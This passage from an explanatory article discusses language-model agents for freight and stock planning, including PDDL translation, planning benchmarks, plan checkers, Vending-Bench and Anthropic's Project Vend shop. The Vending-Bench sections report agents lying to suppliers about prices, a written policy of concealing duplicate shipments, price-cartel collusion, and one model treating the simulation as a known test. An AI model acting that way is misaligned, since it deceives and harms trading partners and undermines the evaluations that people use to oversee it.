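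The estimate is an average over all the examples within $d$, although Yang and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the probability of a correct reading. The new request lies at the edge of that region, where the probability can be lower than the average. Suppose another request lies farther out, at a distance that takes in 80 examples, 68 of them planning requests, which gives an estimate of 0.85. Only 11 of the 20 examples between the two distances are planning requests, so the true probability for a request out there is closer to 55 per cent. An operator shouldn't read 0.85 as a guarantee, but the estimate can still be useful for deciding when to ask, because a request farther from the centre gets a lower figure.

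Yang and colleagues used the estimates to fine-tune the language model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, on 100 examples so that it favoured interpretations with higher estimates. In a test with airlift requests, its accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.96, higher than that of much larger models without this fine-tuning, including GPT-5. Most of the gain seems to come from the clusters. A version that kept them but replaced the formula with an ordinary confidence score reached 0.92, while one without clusters reached 0.75. Yang and colleagues also define accuracy over only the requests that pass the threshold, so part of the gain may come from excluding hard requests.

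The estimate covers only what kind of request the agent has received. An agent can be almost certain that "get the fish to Frankfurt by Thursday morning" is a planning problem and still leave the 1 °C limit out of the PDDL goal. Yang and colleagues do not provide guarantees for the whole process from request to plan, which they leave to future work.

Somebody also has to write the actions, with their preconditions and effects. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (February 2025) tested twenty language models on such tasks. Some could write actions to complete a PDDL model, and some could help turn instructions in ordinary language into planning problems. But a language model that did well on one task could be among the worst on another, so an operator who sees a well-written goal cannot assume that the actions are right too. Language models released since then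 have become much better at planning itself.

### Writing the plan directly

For several years, studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that this is no longer true. The study used eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking and truck deliveries, with 45 new tasks of each type to reduce the risk that the tasks had appeared in the models' training data. Each model received the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other types of problem and a list of common mistakes, and had to write the whole plan without using other software. A program called VAL then checked the plan.

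They also ran every task with the names of actions, facts and objects, such as "drive" and "truck", replaced by random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the problem. The table shows how many tasks each program solved. The "Transport" tasks are the ones with deliveries by truck.

| Program | All 360 tasks | All 360, random names | Transport (45 tasks) | Transport, random names |
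|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 33 | 33 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 | 32 | 32 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 30 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 27 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved none of the tasks. Some of the successful plans had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved the most tasks, but its lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, depends on a sandwich-making problem called Childsnack. Gemini solved 44 Childsnack tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu leads by 211 to 201.

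The tests with random names show how much a language model relies on what words mean. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks with random names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 per cent fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight task types, including Transport, from their structure alone, so familiarity may have helped. But it solved seven fewer tasks in those four types and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, which suggests that familiarity isn't the main explanation for its smaller drop.

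These results leave out two things that matter for freight. Any valid plan counted as a success, however long the detour, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan. The tasks also involved no durations or changing quantities, so they didn't test planning for cargo that spoils, like the fish. Language models can also need far more hardware. The classical planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a truck would have to send its problem to a data centre and wait for the answer. OpenAI, Google and others have released newer models since these tests, so the totals may already understate what language models can do.

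### What a plan checker cannot check

A sound classical planner returns either a valid plan or no plan. A language model can also return a plan with an impossible step, so Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL, a program that simulates the plan step by step in the formal model. A plan that passes this check works in that model.

Suppose a language model writes the PDDL file for the fish delivery and leaves out the booking rule at the Kassel warehouse. The checker will accept a plan to drive to Kassel and unload, because the file requires only that the truck is there with the fish on board. The checker is working correctly, but its only information about Kassel comes from the file, so it would accept the same plan if the warehouse had burned down. Checking the file requires evidence from outside it, such as a call to the warehouse, records of earlier trips, or an observation that contradicts a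 prediction.

A better planner cannot make up for conditions missing from its model of the world. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 per cent of the formal models a language model writes omit a condition that ruins the delivery, and that 10 per cent of its plans contain an error that a checker would catch. If the two kinds of error are independent, $0.85 \times 0.9$, or 76.5 per cent, of deliveries succeed without a checker. With a perfect checker and corrected plans, 85 per cent succeed, and any further improvement has to come from better models of the world.

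Having a second language model review the file helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on the same texts may both miss the booking rule if those texts rarely mention such rules.

A dispatcher can at least read a PDDL file, notice that it contains no road closures, or mark the booking rule as a possible precondition so that a planner can calculate plan robustness. When a language model writes the plan directly from a request in English, there may be no such file. An operator can ask the language model what it assumes about Kassel, but the answer is more text from the same network and may not match what the network relied on to produce the plan. In theory, an outsider could reconstruct the agent's world model from its choices, but they would learn nothing about a condition that none of the test goals involved. This is a good reason to use a language model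 as a translator even when it could write the plan unaided.

Formal files can be wrong too. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) point out that a company's written knowledge can differ greatly from what its people do. They propose that an AI system should compare each problem with its available knowledge and return control to a person when it detects a gap. One of their cases is a paint inspection system that encounters a new car part with unknown properties. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and the car part is a favourable case because the system can detect that the part is new. If a booking rule is missing, the system can't detect the gap until the truck is at the gate.

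### A simulated year of ordering stock

An agent that manages a stock of goods has to order before it runs out, allow for delivery times and cope with unreliable suppliers. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether language models could do this over long periods. Each model ran a simulated vending machine, placing orders, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The individual tasks are easy, but a run involves more than 20 million tokens, or fragments of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule.

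*Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder second version of the test. Andon Labs, which runs it, added suppliers who overcharge or switch the goods, late deliveries, bankruptcies among trusted suppliers, and customers who demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders by email and moves the goods from storage to the vending machine. If it can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

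Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances in September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

The averages come from only five or six runs per model (Andon Labs gives both numbers), so small differences mean little. Newer models don't always earn more; Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. That figure is a calculation of what is possible in the simulation, and no person is known to have earned that much there.

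Language models that plan share some failures with simpler agents. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, which once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. The supplier had gone out of business. An agent with an explicit model of its environment could have, as a precondition for payment, that the supplier has recently confirmed the order, and an engineer could check whether the model included that precondition.

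In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a simulation after identifying it as a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled details from the paper about the simulation, including that each product has a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and missed the wholesale discount by placing only small orders.

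Much of what Fable 5.2 recalled was correct, since the published description of the test does mention dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. But a bankrupt supplier delivers nothing even if the bankruptcy is staged, so suspecting a test did little to help the agent decide how much to order. Nobody at Andon Labs had put the paper into the agent's world model. It was presumably in the training text, and an engineer listing the agent's assumptions beforehand would probably not have thought of it. The episode also weakens the test as evidence about real operations, because an agent that thinks a disruption is part of a test may act differently when it thinks the disruption is real.

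The final balance does not measure how the agent's actions affect others. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, which the supplier then matched. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. These are side effects in the earlier sense, except that the deception helped the agent towards its goal. Deception isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. In a freight network like the one in Bremen, where agents trade knowledge, a false price or a false report of a free loading bay would end up in another agent's world model.

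Andon Labs also runs an "arena" in which several models operate machines at the same location and can trade with each other. In its September post, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games between the three newest models. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Two versions of the same product can therefore behave quite differently towards competitors, and an operator might not discover this until after an upgrade.

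### A real shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

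The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An operator who had read only that plan would have wrongly expected the discounts to end.

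For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On another occasion, it referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Unlike a missing precondition or a stale fact, these errors added things to the agent's picture of the world that had never been true. Engineers who write a model by hand rarely make this kind of mistake. Plan robustness relies on a list of possible omissions, which would not reveal such an error.

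The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. In planning terms, Anthropic had added an explicit precondition to an agent whose other conditions were hidden in its weights.

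Adding a second agent as manager helped less. The manager, named Seymour Cash, set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which makes the manager a poor backup.

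In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance. Both agents approved and began to work out the terms. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan. The law is public, so it may well have been in the training text. Anthropic doesn't report whether either agent could have described the law if asked, but neither applied it while planning.

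Performance improved between the phases, but the cause is hard to identify because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The agents still needed considerable human help to stock the shelves and get out of trouble with customers.

### Conditions that a designer forgot

The main argument for language models is that they may supply conditions a designer forgot, and the failures in the shop don't refute it. A STRIPS-style model of a cold store contains only what somebody typed in. A language model has processed text about bookings, customs papers, driving hours and allergies, so no engineer has to add each subject. One reason Corrêa and colleagues give for combining language models with classical planners is the ability to work with incomplete specifications and unfamiliar problems. Their experiments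 don't test that ability, because every task came with a complete formal model. If the file contained no action for calling the warehouse, VAL would reject a plan that sensibly added one.

A direct test would be to delete known preconditions from working planning models, then count how many a language model restores and how many false ones it adds. Some language models can write actions to complete a PDDL model, which suggests they might restore some preconditions, but doesn't show that they would notice an omission nobody had pointed out.

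An operator can use a language model to suggest conditions that a plan may have missed, and leave a dispatcher to check whether they apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model suggests ten conditions that the Kassel warehouse might impose. Checking each one takes the dispatcher three minutes, at €1 a minute, so checking all ten costs €30. If breaking a real condition would ruin a load worth €20,000, the checks are worth the money when the chance of finding such a condition is above 0.15 per cent, even if most of the suggestions are wrong.

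When nobody has time to check the suggestions, the agent should enter them as possible preconditions with rough probabilities, because treating all ten as definite preconditions may leave it with no plan.

A language model's suggestions will be best on subjects many people have written about, such as customs rules or handling fresh fish, and worst on a procedure that one warehouse introduced last week and posted on a sheet of paper at the gate.
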